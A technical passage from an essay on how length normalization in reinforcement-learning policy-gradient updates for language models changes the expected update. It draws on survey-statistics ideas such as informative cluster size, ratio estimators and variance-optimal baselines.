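Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, works out what the per-response mean estimates. The derivation rests on the identity from which the policy gradient itself comes: for any quantity $f$ that a finished response determines, $\mathbb{E}[fS]=\nabla\mathbb{E}[f]$. Taking $f$ to be $R/L$ and then $1/L$, with the baseline $b$ held fixed, gives

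$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(R-b)\,S}{L}\Big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R}{L}\Big]-b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big]$$

Dividing by response length keeps the baseline in the expected update, where it multiplies the gradient of the average inverse length. Without the division, the last term would be $b\,\nabla 1$, which is zero. A more accurate estimate of the prompt's typical reward doesn't remove this term.

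An invented example shows how the per-response mean changes the direction of the expected update. A policy chooses with equal probability among a correct response of 100 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens and a wrong response of 1,000 tokens. Each response has its own adjustable logit, from which the model computes its probability. The baseline is the true success rate, two thirds. The policy gradient moves the logits in the proportions +1, +1 and −2, while the expected update under the per-response mean moves them in the proportions +7, −2 and −5.

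So the long correct response becomes *less* likely, even though its advantage is positive. Its upward push is a tenth as strong as that of the short correct response, and making the short one more likely lowers the probability of the other two. The overall chance of a correct answer still rises in this example, but Schwab constructs cases in which it falls.

Schwab proves that if all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses another, the expected update has the same direction as the policy gradient and differs only in size. The direction can change only if lengths vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones.

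Schwab shows that when the per-response mean is used with the usual baseline, the mean reward, the expected update need not be the gradient of any function, so the per-response mean may not maximise any objective. If the baseline is instead $\mathbb{E}[R/L]/\mathbb{E}[1/L]$, the expected update is the gradient of that same expression, up to a positive factor. The expression is a success rate that weights each response by the inverse of its length. In the example this weighted rate is 92%, while the ordinary success rate is 67%. A model could raise the weighted rate by shortening its correct responses, without solving any more problems.

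### The covariance between length and per-token value

The gap between the token mean and the per-response mean has a simple formula. Take the covariance of a response's length with its per-token value $Y/L$, and multiply out the definition:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(L,\frac{Y}{L}\Big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[L\cdot\frac{Y}{L}\Big]-\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Y}{L}\Big]=\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Y}{L}\Big]$$

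Dividing by the mean length gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[L]}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Y}{L}\Big]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,\,Y/L)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

The two estimands agree for a given parameter exactly when length and per-token value are uncorrelated for that parameter.

We can check the formula by treating the four lengths used earlier, 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 tokens, as the whole population. Suppose the per-token values for one parameter are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are then 40, 60, 60 and 100, which sum to 260 over 2,000 tokens, so the ratio of means is 0.13. The mean of the four per-token values is 0.20. The mean total is 65 and the mean length is 500, so the covariance between length and per-token value is 65 − 500 × 0.20 = −35. Dividing by the mean length gives −0.07, which equals 0.13 − 0.20.

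The covariance is negative because the short responses have higher per-token values. The per-response mean gives those responses more weight than the token mean does, so it is larger. For another parameter, the covariance may be positive or zero. Some entries of the full gradient therefore increase relative to others, which changes its direction, not just its size.

### Informative cluster size

Biostatisticians call this situation informative cluster size, meaning that the size of a cluster is related to what researchers measure in it. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, credit the definition to several papers from the early 2000s and give two standard examples. In dental studies, each patient is a cluster of teeth, and patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones. In toxicology, each litter is a cluster, and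 a mother that is more sensitive to a poison may have a smaller litter and a higher proportion of deformed pups.

An average over all teeth in a dental study gives more weight to people with healthy teeth, because they have more teeth left. To correct for this, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, picked one tooth at random from each patient, analysed the resulting dataset, repeated this many times and averaged the results. Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003), in *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative*, got the same result in large samples with much less computing by weighting each tooth by one divided by the number of teeth that patient has.

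If we treat teeth as tokens and patients as responses, Williamson and colleagues' weighting is the per-response mean. They divide by cluster size to prevent large clusters from dominating, whereas Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, regard the same division as the bias. These judgements don't conflict, because the estimands differ. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, explain that equal weights give estimates for the population of all cluster members, while inverse-size weights give estimates for a typical member of a typical cluster. A dentist may well want to know about the typical patient, but someone who wants to increase average reward needs the policy gradient, which is a mean of per-response totals.

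Medical trials that randomise whole hospitals, schools or villages face the same choice. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The effect averages about 1.4 across participants and 3 across clusters. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, they favour averaging across participants. If the programme aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, and each doctor's patients form a cluster, the average across doctors may also be of interest.

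They also warn that analysts often choose a method for technical reasons and so change the estimand without noticing. The division by length may have entered reinforcement learning in a similar way, if Liu and colleagues are right that it is left over from pretraining code.

The two averages can agree even when outcomes vary with size. Suppose patients in large hospitals do worse than those in small ones, but the treatment helps both groups equally. Kahan and colleagues point out that the two averages of the treatment effect, measured as a difference in means, are then the same. They differ only if the *effect* varies with hospital size. Likewise, if wrong responses are longer in training, it doesn't follow that the averaging rule changes the direction of the update. The covariance that matters is between length and the advantage-weighted score per token, which is harder to plot than accuracy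 against length. Schwab's result for correct responses of one length and wrong responses of another is an example.

Many weightings lie between equal weight per element and equal weight per cluster. Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, write them as one family. If $\bar Y$ is the average outcome in a cluster and $\lambda$ is the cluster's weight, the estimand is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda\bar Y]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$. Setting $\lambda$ to the cluster's size gives the average over individuals, and setting it to 1 gives the average over clusters. Lee and colleagues note that the models trial statisticians conventionally use weight clusters by amounts that depend on the data, not by a $\lambda$ that someone chose, so these models estimate neither average when cluster sizes are informative. A token mean that a trainer computes piece by piece has the same problem.

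More data doesn't solve this. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* that an estimator that targets one of the averages may be biased for the other. Kahan (2024) adds in *Mind the Gap* that the impact should in theory be the same with few clusters as with many. Increasing the batch to 10,000 responses makes the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y/L]$ more precise but doesn't change which average is being estimated.

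If cluster size is not informative, all these weightings estimate the same quantity, and an analyst can pick the least noisy one. For this reason, *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) develops hypothesis tests for informative cluster size. A rough equivalent in training would be to compute the gradient of the same large batch under both rules and compare the directions of the two gradients. A difference that persists over many batches is the covariance term.

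### The small-sample bias of the token mean

The token mean is a ratio estimator, since it divides the total token loss in a batch by the number of tokens. Because that denominator is random, the token mean is generally a biased estimate of the ratio of the two totals' expected values. A batch that happens to contain short responses has a small denominator, so each of its token losses gets more weight.

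Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, gives the size of the error for a sample of $n$ clusters. In the notation used here, for a ratio of response totals to lengths, it is

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[L]}\,\big(C_L^2-C_{LY}\big),\qquad C_L^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\mathbb{E}[L]^2},\quad C_{LY}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,Y)}{\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}$$

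with a remainder of order $1/n^2$. $C_L$ is the coefficient of variation of the lengths, their standard deviation as a fraction of their mean. The bracket is zero if a straight line fitted to $Y$ against $L$ passes through the origin, so that totals grow in proportion to length.

For the population of four lengths, $C_L^2$ is 0.46 and $C_{LY}$ is 0.215, so the bias is about $0.032/n$. The table gives the expected token mean for a batch of $n$ independent draws from those four responses. The first three values are exact, and the value for $n = 64$ comes from the formula.

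| Responses in the batch | Expected token mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | 0.1596 |
| 4 | 0.1413 |
| 64 | 0.1305 |
| Limit for large batches | 0.1300 |

With a single response in the batch, the token mean equals that response's per-token value, so its expectation is 0.20, the same as that of the per-response mean. As the batch grows, the expectation approaches 0.13. The token mean of a small batch is therefore biased toward the per-response mean, and for a batch of $n$ responses this bias shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

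In most training runs the remnant is negligible, provided that the trainer really does take the mean over the whole batch. Mussa cites a rule from Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977): the bias is small compared with the standard error when the coefficient of variation of the denominator is below 0.1. For the mean length of $n$ responses that coefficient is $C_L/\sqrt n$. With lengths as uneven as these four, it is below 0.1 from 47 responses on, and many batches contain hundreds. (The formula assumes independent draws. Responses to the same prompt share a baseline, so it gives the order of magnitude, not an exact value.)

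Mussa reports Lahiri's 1951 result that the ratio estimator is exactly unbiased if the chance of drawing a sample is proportional to its total size. A trainer can't easily make token-heavy batches more likely, but it can get the same expectation, up to a constant, by multiplying each batch's token mean by the number of tokens in the batch. The product is the sum of the $Y_i$, which the constant divisor also uses, up to a scale factor. The constant divisor can therefore be seen as a token mean with Lahiri's correction included.

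Surveyors accept the bias because the ratio is often less noisy than the plain mean. A sample with unusually many large households has both too many trips and too many people, so dividing one by the other cancels much of the error. Mussa's condition for lower variance is a sufficiently strong positive correlation between totals and sizes. That correlation isn't guaranteed in training, where a long response can have a large positive or negative total depending on the sign of its advantage. Even in the four-response population, where every total is positive, Mussa's formula gives the token mean a variance about 26% larger than that of the plain mean.

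### Prompts as strata

A batch usually contains a group of responses for each of many prompts. In survey terms, each prompt is a stratum, a subdivision of the population that the surveyor samples separately. The combined ratio estimator adds up the totals and the sizes over all strata, then divides the summed total by the summed size. The separate ratio estimator divides within each stratum, then combines the results.

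verl's whole-batch token mean is a combined ratio estimator. The formula in *DAPO*, which takes a token mean over each prompt's responses and then averages over prompts, is of the separate kind. So it has the small-sample bias of a group of, say, eight responses, and adding prompts doesn't help.

Mussa, following Cochran, explains that when a survey draws a small sample from each of many strata and the biases mostly have the same sign, the biases add up while the random errors partly cancel. With 100 strata, the bias of the overall total is about 100 times that of one stratum, but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large. In an average over prompts, the noise therefore shrinks as the batch grows, while the bias stays the same. If every prompt had the earlier population of four responses, with four draws per prompt, the separate estimator would average 0.1413 whether the batch had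 one prompt or a thousand. The combined estimator's average would fall to 0.1301 with 64 prompts.

For a given parameter, the biases have the same sign if long responses have lower per-token values than short ones on most prompts, or higher values on most prompts. Mussa reports that Goodman and Hartley found in 1958 that biases of the same sign often occur in surveys. How often they occur in language-model gradients has to be measured. Even so, the effect is fairly mild with groups of eight, about 4% for the four-response population.

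A larger effect has nothing to do with small samples. A surveyor who uses the separate estimator multiplies each stratum's ratio by the stratum's known size before adding the results, and this restores the right total. The formula in *DAPO* leaves out that multiplication and gives every prompt's ratio equal weight. With unlimited responses per prompt, it would estimate the average over prompts of

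$$\frac{\text{policy gradient for the prompt}}{\text{mean response length for the prompt}}$$

In the earlier example, the hard problem's responses contain four times as many tokens as the easy problem's. The policy gradient and the combined estimator both give the two prompts' gradients equal weight. The separate estimator gives the easy problem's gradient four times the weight of the hard one's. The direction for each prompt is still right, but the sum overweights prompts with short responses. The per-response mean also changes the direction within a prompt. It is the extreme case of the separate estimator, in which each response is its own stratum, with a sample of one.

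Whether the extra weight on prompts with long answers does harm depends on the data. These prompts are often the hard ones, and a strong model may have the most to learn from them. But if a developer wants to weight prompts unequally, it is better to choose the weights directly than to let response lengths determine them.

### Random tokens and random responses

If a teacher asks every pupil in a school how many children are in their family, the average answer overestimates the average number of children per family, because a family with four children at the school is counted four times instead of once. Statisticians call this length-biased (or size-biased) sampling.

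Sampling tokens works like sampling the pupils. In the running example, a response picked at random from the four has a 25% chance of being the 1,000-token one, while a token picked at random has a 50% chance of belonging to that response. The average response has 500 tokens, but the response containing a random token has 730 on average. In general, the latter average is $\mathbb{E}[L^2]/\mathbb{E}[L]$, which equals the mean length times $1+C_L^2$.

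So a token mean can be read as an average of per-token values over a length-biased sample of responses. The same applies to anything a trainer logs as an average over tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the 100- and 300-token responses are the correct ones, as before, half of the responses in the batch are correct, but they contain only 20% of the tokens. A logged token average may change during training merely because the long responses are of a different kind than before.

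Survey statisticians correct for unequal chances of selection by dividing each sampled value by its probability of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the mean adds up the results and divides by the known population size. The Hájek estimator divides the same sum by the sum of the inverse selection probabilities in the sample, which estimates the population size. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased, while the Hájek estimator has a small bias because it is a ratio of two estimates, but it can be used when the population size is unknown.

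If the bus survey selects each household with probability 1/100, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of trips per resident is 100 times the number of sampled trips, divided by the number of residents in the town's records. The Hájek estimate divides instead by 100 times the number of people interviewed. The factors of 100 cancel, so the estimate is the number of sampled trips divided by the number of people interviewed.

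The token mean has the Hájek form, with the number of tokens in the batch as its denominator. The constant divisor has the Horvitz–Thompson form, except that it uses $M$ in place of the true mean length, which is unknown and changes after every update. If $M$ equaled the true mean length, the two rules would have the same estimand, and the constant divisor would estimate it without bias. With any other $M$, the estimate is off by a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

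A content-moderation system at Pinterest uses both forms. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure the share of *views* that went to violating content, not the share of posts, so a post with a million views should count a million times as much as a post with one. Views correspond to tokens, and posts to responses. They sample posts with unequal probabilities, have a language model label them, and divide each post's contribution by its probability. For a breakdown such as by country, they use the exact number of views as the denominator when it is available in the logs. Otherwise they estimate the denominator from the same sample, which makes the result a ratio of two estimates.

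They first decided what to measure, which included weighting posts by views, and then chose an estimator. Papers on averaging rules more often start with the formula and discuss its weights later.

### The same statistics in machine learning

Two machine-learning papers from 2026 do reason about averages over tokens in these terms, though neither applies them to the reward-based policy gradient.

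In *TV-Regulated OPD*, Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026) study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. Their method makes smaller updates as the student agrees more with the teacher, so it needs to measure how much the two models disagree. For each token, they estimate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. They then average these estimates over all tokens in the batch.

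They point out that this average is a ratio estimator. It is consistent, so it approaches the right value as the number of responses grows, but it can be biased for any finite batch. In their example, responses have at most two tokens. The student ends the response at the first token with probability 1/2, and the teacher with probability 1/4. If the response continues, the two models agree on the second token. The estimated disagreement is 1/2 over one token when the student stops, and 0 over two tokens when it continues. A batch of one response therefore gives 1/4 on average, which is the mean of ratios. The right value is the ratio of means, which is 1/4 divided by 3/2, or 1/6, so a batch of one overstates the disagreement per token by half on average.

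Xiao and colleagues also note that averaging over each response first would estimate the 1/4, which they treat as a different quantity, not a worse estimate of the same one. Their code computes the combined ratio because it adds up disagreement and token counts across all pieces of the batch and all devices before dividing.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model to predict, at each point in a response, how much text is still to come. They chose the token mean for its loss and rejected the per-response mean, because the weight $1/L$ depends on the future. Take a point from which half of the continuations give a response of 100 tokens in total and half give 1,000. A predictor of total length that minimises squared error should learn the average, 550. If each case has weight $1/L$, the short continuation counts ten times as much as the long one, and the predictor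 learns 182. (The numbers are only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues predict a transformed length that lies between −1 and 0, but their proof covers the same effect.)

They contrast this with weights that depend only on the text so far. Such a weight makes some points in a response matter more than others, but it is the same for every continuation from a given point, so it cancels and doesn't change the best prediction there.

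This distinction also explains why the baseline no longer cancels in the per-response mean. Given the text so far, the next token's score averages to zero, and multiplying it by a weight that depends only on that text keeps the average at zero. But $1/L$ also depends on the next token, which may be the end marker. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the student stops after one token or continues to two with equal probability. The score with respect to the log-odds of stopping is +0.5 if it stops and −0.5 if it continues, so the average is zero. Dividing by length gives +0.5 and −0.25, and the average becomes 0.125. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward therefore adds $-0.125\,b$ to the expected update of those log-odds, whereas it adds nothing to the policy gradient.

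## When a length-weighted update is wrong or noisy

Dividing by length changes the expected update, but each training step uses the gradient from a single batch, which can be far from its expectation. The best statistical argument for dividing by length is that long responses have noisier gradients, so giving them less weight may help.

### Why long responses are noisier

The score of a response is the sum of its token scores. Given the text before it, each token's score averages to zero, so the sum behaves like a random walk. For a response of $L$ tokens, its typical distance from the starting point grows with $\sqrt L$, and the squared distance grows with $L$. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify this growth as one of two main sources of gradient noise. The other is that a single reward at the end multiplies every token's score, so luck in the outcome affects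 all of them. They observe that models often learn well for hundreds of steps until the gradient suddenly surges and test performance collapses.

If the score behaved purely as a random walk, a 10,000-token response would have a score about ten times as large as a 100-token response. Dividing by length would overcorrect, making the long response's contribution about a tenth of the short one's. Dividing by $\sqrt L$ would make the two about equal.

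In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked directly how the noise grows with response length. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write 128 responses to one mathematics problem and computed each response's gradient without dividing by length. They treated the average of the 128 gradients as the true gradient and measured each response's squared distance from it. In the attention weights of the model's last layer, that distance grew roughly in proportion to length. They found the same pattern with two more problems and in a layer in the middle of the network.

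That is good evidence that long responses are further from the average, but weaker evidence that they are merely noisier. They would also be further from the pooled average if they pushed the model in a systematically different direction from short ones, and this measurement can't distinguish noise from a systematic difference.

### VL Norm and its assumption

He and colleagues turn the measurement into an averaging rule. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$, which is its advantage times its score. They assume that the $g_i$ are independent, that each has the policy gradient $\nabla J$ as its expectation, and that each has variance $V L_i$ for some constant $V$. They then look for weights $x_i$ that add up to $1/M$ and make the variance of $\sum_i x_i g_i$ as small as possible:

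$$\min_x\ V\sum_i L_i x_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=\frac1M\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-1}}{\sum_j L_j^{-1}}$$

This is the standard way to combine measurements of unequal precision. If one of two thermometers in a room has four times the variance of the other, the best weighted average gives the noisier one a quarter of the other's weight.

The published method, VL Norm, replaces $L^{-1}$ with $L^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the constant divisor. For the running example, with responses of 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the assumptions give the shares and noise levels below. Noise is the standard deviation of the update divided by the size of its expectation, scaled so that the lowest value is 1.

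| $\alpha$ | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 600 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 21% | 29% | 38% | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 23% | 28% | 31% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

The token mean has the same relative noise as the constant divisor, and the per-response mean has the same relative noise as VL Norm at $\alpha=1$. Going halfway to $\alpha=1$ removes three quarters of the excess relative noise.

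He et al. argue that VL Norm is unbiased for every $\alpha$ because its weights always add up to $1/M$. I think the argument's first assumption is wrong.

 

A response's length and gradient both depend on the text the model writes, so the step is valid only if every $g_i$ still has expectation $\nabla J$ once its length is known. This isn't guaranteed, and it fails whenever the expected gradient varies with length, which is called informative cluster size.

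In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the short and long responses have very different average gradients. One correct response had 100 tokens, while another correct response and a wrong one had 1,000 each. The policy gradient moves their logits, in that order, in the proportions +1, +1 and −2. The average gradient has the proportions +2, −1 and −1 among responses of 100 tokens, and +1, +4 and −5 among responses of 1,000 tokens. Neither group estimates the policy gradient by itself, because the policy gradient averages over both groups in the proportions in which the model produces them. Giving the less noisy group more weight therefore changes what the average estimates.

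In large groups, VL Norm approaches

$$\frac1M\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^{-\alpha}\,Y]}{\mathbb{E}[L^{-\alpha}]}$$

where $Y$ is again the advantage times the score. This equals $\nabla J/M$ only if $L^{-\alpha}$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, or if $\alpha$ is 0.

At $\alpha=1$ the numerator is $\mathbb{E}[Y/L]$, the quantity that the per-response mean estimates. In every group, VL Norm's weight on a response equals the per-response mean's weight times the ratio of the harmonic mean of the lengths to $M$. This ratio is the same for all responses in the group (250/1,000, or a quarter, in the running example), so the two updates point in the same direction. A proof that one is unbiased in direction would therefore also apply to the other.

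The extra factor stops the update from shrinking as responses grow longer. He and colleagues attribute only this bias to the per-response mean, since their table lists the mean's expected update as a multiple of $\nabla J$. VL Norm removes the shrinkage, though Adam already removes much of it.

The paper acknowledges that a shared baseline makes the responses in a group dependent on each other, but it does not discuss how the gradient depends on length. It comes close when it suggests that $\alpha=0.75$ worked better than 1 on mathematics because long responses carry richer learning signals there. If they do, long responses differ from short ones in the signal they carry as well as in their noise.

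The noise argument still has some merit, because a biased estimate with little noise can be closer to the true gradient than an unbiased one with a lot. In the running example, the assumed noise model gives the per-response mean half the relative variance of the token mean. If the per-response mean's bias is a fifth as long as the gradient, its total squared error is still smaller than the token mean's when the token mean's noise exceeds about 28% of the gradient's length. That could easily happen with small batches, and VL Norm did well in most of its own experiments. But larger batches reduce the noise without reducing the bias.

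### Why no length weight does both jobs

When responses differ in length, no weight that depends only on length can both keep the expected update pointing in the right direction for every policy and stop long responses from dominating. If a rule gives two lengths different per-token weights, we can use those lengths to build a three-response example like the one above, in which the expected update points the wrong way. Keeping the right direction for every policy therefore requires a constant weight per token, while giving each response an equal share requires a per-token weight of $1/L$.

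Schwab cites a July 2026 paper by Fei Ding and colleagues, *On the impossibility of unbiased and length-invariant policy optimization with outcome rewards*, which studies this conflict for different classes of policies. Schwab adds that a biased update direction is not necessarily harmful.

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training compares responses that are not comparable to begin with. They construct training pairs of equal length instead of correcting the loss afterwards. The three averaging rules agree when lengths are equal, but how the pairs are made then matters, because selecting or cutting text by length also changes what the batch represents.

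### An update that lowers the success rate

A wrong update direction is tolerable if it still raises the success rate. Schwab examines when the per-response mean, with the average reward as its baseline, raises that rate and when it lowers it. The analysis is motivated by training agents on requests that can't be repeated, where each request supplies one attempt and the baseline comes from the whole batch. But the central example has only one prompt and applies just as well to a GRPO group.

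In that example, a policy chooses among three responses, each with its own adjustable logit. It already succeeds 90% of the time, mostly by choosing a long correct response. Another correct response is only one token long.

| | Wrong, 100 tokens | Correct, 1 token | Correct, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Policy gradient (logits) | −0.090 | +0.010 | +0.080 |
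| Per-response mean (logits) | −0.00189 | +0.00901 | −0.00712 |
| Change in probability under the per-response mean | +0.00031 | +0.00140 | −0.00171 |

The last row gives the change per unit of step size, for a very small step. The wrong response becomes more likely even though its logit falls, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, and the logit of the long correct response falls further. The long correct response's probability drops by 0.00171, with 82% of that going to the one-token response and 18% to the wrong response.

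Sampling more responses doesn't help. Schwab shows that the expected update from a batch of $B$ responses is this same vector times $1-1/B$. The baseline isn't the problem either, since 0.9 is the exact success rate.

The reversal happens only in extreme cases. With these probabilities, success falls only if the long responses are more than about 32.7 times as long as the short one. With three equally likely responses, success rises at any length ratio, according to Schwab's formula. Schwab also checked 1,176 policies spread evenly over the possible probabilities. The update lowered success for none of them at length ratios up to 10, for 3 at a ratio of 20, for 104 at 50, and for 156 (13%) at 100. These shares of a grid are little evidence of how often real models get into such a state, but a batch with responses of 100 and 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 100.

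A general formula shows where the harm comes from. For rewards of 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(R-J)\,S}{L}\Big]=c\,\nabla J+J(1-J)\,(C_+-C_-)$$

Here $c$ is a weighted average of the mean inverse lengths of correct and wrong responses, so it is positive. $C_+$ is the covariance between inverse length and score among the correct responses, and $C_-$ is the same covariance among the wrong ones. The term $c\,\nabla J$ always points in the direction that increases $J$. The covariance term moves probability between responses that received the same reward, towards shorter ones among the correct responses and towards longer ones among the wrong responses. Success is sure to rise if the covariance term has a smaller norm than $c\,\nabla J$.

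In the example, $c\,\nabla J$ would raise success by 0.00031 per unit step, but the covariance term lowers it by 0.00062. The risk arises when a model has two kinds of correct response, one common and long, the other rare and very short.

### When success cannot fall

Schwab also proves a reassuring result. It concerns the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities and not by how much it changes the logits. If the policy can adjust the probability of every response freely, and each response is always right or always wrong, a small natural-gradient step with the per-response mean never lowers the success rate. With the prompt's own success rate as the baseline, the rate of increase is

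$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(R-J)^2}{L}\Big]$$

which can't be negative.

In the example, the natural step applies the ordinary step's three logit changes directly to the probabilities. The wrong response then loses 0.00189, which equals the gain in success. The long correct response still loses 0.00712 to the one-token response, so the preference for short correct answers remains, but it no longer reduces the gain in success.

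Language models don't meet the theorem's condition, because all their responses share the same parameters. Schwab shows that this sharing can make the theorem's conclusion fail. In the example, a single parameter controls the logits of three responses. For every 1 unit that increasing the parameter adds to the short correct response's logit, it adds 8 to the long correct response's and subtracts 9 from the wrong response's. Increasing the parameter therefore improves the policy, but the length-weighted update decreases it. With only one parameter, the natural gradient decreases it too.

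When the average reward is the baseline, the update need not be the gradient of any objective. For one prompt with freely adjustable probabilities and 0-or-1 rewards that are not all equal, the update is the gradient of a function only if all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses have one length. Otherwise, summing the update's component along some path that returns to its starting point gives a positive total. For a gradient, that total would be zero, so training with this rule can't be described as climbing a fixed objective.

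In principle, a developer can tell from logged responses whether a run is in the bad regime by estimating the inner product of the policy gradient and the length-weighted update, which is negative when a small step lowers success. The obvious estimate uses the same responses for both factors, and in Schwab's example it has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49. Schwab derives an unbiased estimate by using different responses for each factor, but it is very noisy. In the example, it gets the sign right 75% of the time with 32 responses and 95% of the time with 512. Even with 512 responses, a confidence interval with a strict guarantee is about a thousand times too wide to determine the sign.

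### Losing early and ending higher

The counterexample covers one small step, but training takes thousands. Schwab therefore built a small artificial task in which every path can be enumerated, so the exact average reward is known throughout training. The policy has nine parameters and chooses between finishing at once, using a tool and revising. Finishing at once takes one step and always earns the full reward. The other branches take 50 to 150 steps, and their rewards, which can be partial, depend on two further choices. At the start, the policy uses the tool 80% of the time and finishes at once 10% of the time, and its average reward is 0.855.

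Schwab scaled all the update rules so that their first expected steps had equal size, then trained each on 8,192 attempts, with 32 random seeds. The results for batches of 32 were:

| Update | Change after 512 attempts | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No division by length | +0.021 | 0.955 |
| Division by each attempt's length | −0.004 | 0.971 |
| The same, with the exact average reward for each request type as baseline | −0.004 | 0.971 |
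| Division by the mean length of all attempts | +0.021 | 0.954 |

Dividing by each attempt's own length made the policy worse at first, as the theory predicts, even with a perfect baseline for each request type. But the policy recovered and finished ahead. When Schwab halved or doubled the step size, the policy still got worse early and finished ahead. In a control where every path had the same length, the curves coincided.

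The late lead probably arises because the shortest path in this task is also one of the best. An update that strongly favours short successes reaches that path quickly after the initial loss. Schwab built the task to exhibit the early reversal, and doesn't offer the late lead as evidence for dividing by length in general. But the late lead does show that an update can start in the wrong direction and still do better over a whole run, so proving that an update is biased isn't enough to determine which rule trains the better model.

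### Weighting the baseline instead

If long responses add the most noise, changing the baseline can reduce it without changing how responses are weighted. When the loss isn't divided by length, any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged, so we can choose the one that gives the least noisy update.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, do this in a method called OPO. The variance of the update depends on $b$ only through $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a known result, an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score:

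$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}\ \approx\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[L\,R]}{\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

Computing $\lVert S\rVert^2$ for every response would take too much compute, so Hao and colleagues assume that the scores of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared score is then proportional to length, which gives the approximation on the right. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the ordinary mean reward is already optimal if reward and squared score are uncorrelated. The length-weighted baseline therefore helps only if correct and wrong responses differ in length.

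They do in the running example, where the two shorter responses are the correct ones. The length-weighted baseline is 400/2,000, or 0.2, while the plain mean is 0.5. Using the length-weighted baseline changes the advantages to +0.8 and −0.2, and the average of $L(R-b)^2$, a proxy for the noise, falls from 125 to 80. With the plain mean, the terms that make tokens less likely outweigh the terms that make them more likely by four to one. The length-weighted baseline always makes the two sides equal.

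There is a small catch. OPO computes the baseline from the same group of responses, including the one it is applied to. For the plain mean this only shrinks the whole update by $(G-1)/G$. For the length-weighted mean, a line of algebra gives

$$R_i-b=\Big(1-\frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\Big)\big(R_i-b_{-i}\big)$$

where $b_{-i}$ is the length-weighted baseline from the other responses. Each advantage shrinks by the response's own share of the tokens. The 100-token response loses 5% of its advantage and the 1,000-token response loses half, so a mild weighting against length comes back in. Using $b_{-i}$ directly would avoid this, and in large groups the effect disappears.

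There is little training evidence for OPO's baseline. Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on three mathematics tests, where OPO scored 95.3 against GRPO's 95.1, 68.5 against 68.0, and 50.0 against 50.2. The GRPO runs also divided advantages by the standard deviation, so these small differences may not come from the length weighting. Schwab reports that the company Cognition uses a length-weighted baseline to reduce variance in SWE-2, which it announced in September 2026.

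Length is also only a rough stand-in for noise. Li and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt differ widely in squared score, which they estimate from the model's output probabilities rather than from length. By their formula, a token that the model picked with probability 0.99 over a single alternative contributes 0.0002, and a token it picked at even odds contributes 0.5, or 2,500 times as much. A long stretch of routine algebra may therefore be less noisy than a short guess. Their method also gives each position in the response its own baseline, based on the noise accumulated up to that point. With this method, groups of 4 responses matched the performance of groups of 32.

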